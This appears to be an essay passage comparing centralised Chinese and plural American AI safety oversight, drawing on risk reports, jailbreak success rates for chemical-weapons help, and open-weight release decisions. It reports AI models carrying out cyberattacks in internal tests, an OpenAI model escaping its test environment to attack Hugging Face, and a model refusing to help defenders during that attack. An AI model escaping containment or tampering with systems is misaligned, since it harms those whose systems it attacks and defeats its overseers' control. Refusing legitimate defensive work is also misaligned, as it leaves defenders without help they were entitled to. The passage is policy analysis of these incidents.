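Anthropic publishes more about its own failings than any Chinese developer is known to. Its August 2026 risk report ran to 186 pages. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that the company raised its estimate of the risk that its models would tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions, from "very low" to "low", after several of them had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. The risk report also disclosed that staff were making heavy use of an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5.

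METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports with access to unpublished company material. Such reviews provide useful redundancy by letting an outside group check a leading developer's claims against confidential evidence. But METR can't make Anthropic change anything, and it sees only what the company agrees to show.

Anthropic has also weakened its commitments to pause development, which a company can do more easily than a legislature can repeal a law. The Future of Life Institute has urged Anthropic to reverse the change.

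The most public failure of summer 2026 was also American. In July an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) considered this the most important news of a week in which Washington and Beijing were arguing over whose models to use. Graylin and colleagues recount that when an American model refused to help with the defence, defenders used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. A safeguard meant to stop attackers had hindered the defenders, and the Chinese model was more useful because it was less restricted.

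### Why the comparison can't isolate centralisation

Only China and the United States have many developers near the frontier, so in effect there is one centralised case and one plural case. Testing more Chinese models would give a more precise picture of China but not of centralisation. The two countries also differ in their access to chips, how long they have done safety research and how much their companies earn abroad.

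Companies in the same country also differ a good deal, and the regime they share can't explain those differences. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often jailbreaks get a model to help with chemical weapons. A single attempt succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon, a fourfold difference between two American models released a day apart. If attempts were independent, 50 of them would have about an even chance of at least one success against GPT-6.2 Astra and a 95% chance against Gemini 4 Neon.

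Open weights make the comparison harder still. Most leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their best models closed and can put filters around them. Part of the gap in safeguards is therefore due to openness. Most of the American models in CAISI's 2025 comparison were closed, though it included gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. A better test would compare Chinese and American open-weight models of similar ability on the same servers, with no outside filters on either. Beijing has encouraged openness, so the regime may have some influence on it, but Graylin's contacts described publishing weights as mainly a commercial decision.

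Differences in capability can distort safety comparisons in either direction. A Chinese model may look safer because it fails at an attack that an American model completes, and an American developer may look more careful because it reached the dangerous capability first and had to write rules for it. The fairest available comparison is probably between Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3, since both can build complete cyber exploits on their own. Anthropic limited its model to selected partners, while Z.ai published its model's weights after two weeks. But comparable models already existed elsewhere by August, so publishing one then did less additional damage than it would have in April.

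Secrecy affects the count of failures most of all. To use invented numbers, suppose developers in each country have ten serious incidents a year, and outsiders learn of six in the United States and one in China. The American record would look six times as bad even though the danger was the same. Chinese developers have disclosed fewer escapes and break-ins, but so few tests have been published that this is very weak evidence of how often they happen.

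### The best case for each side

A defender of centralised regimes could argue that Chinese rules have worked where the state insisted on them. Chinese chatbots avoid forbidden political content much more consistently than foreign ones do, which shows that a regulator can change how many companies train their models. There is no technical barrier to requiring tests for cyber or biological capabilities in the same way. Several Chinese model families' cyber risk scores fell even without such a rule, GLM-5.2 resisted known hijacking attacks, and Z.ai delayed a release. The models known to have escaped their tests and committed break-ins came from American laboratories. On this view, Chinese oversight has been adequate for models that were some months behind, and Beijing can tighten it when they catch up.

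GLM-5.3 has already come close in hacking skill, and because its weights are public, regulators could not recall them with a rule adopted next year.

Defenders of plural regimes can point to better safeguards on the leading models, nine published American frameworks and two official interventions over severe harm. Foreign testers revealed most of the serious faults in Chinese models, while developers, private evaluators and government institutes revealed the faults in American models. If one of these groups misses a fault or gives a wrong warning, another may correct the mistake.

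However, much of that record depends on companies' voluntary choices. OpenAI could lawfully have released GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic could have refused to show METR any unpublished material. The evidence that companies in plural regimes are more careful is therefore stronger than the evidence that governments there would stop a careless company.
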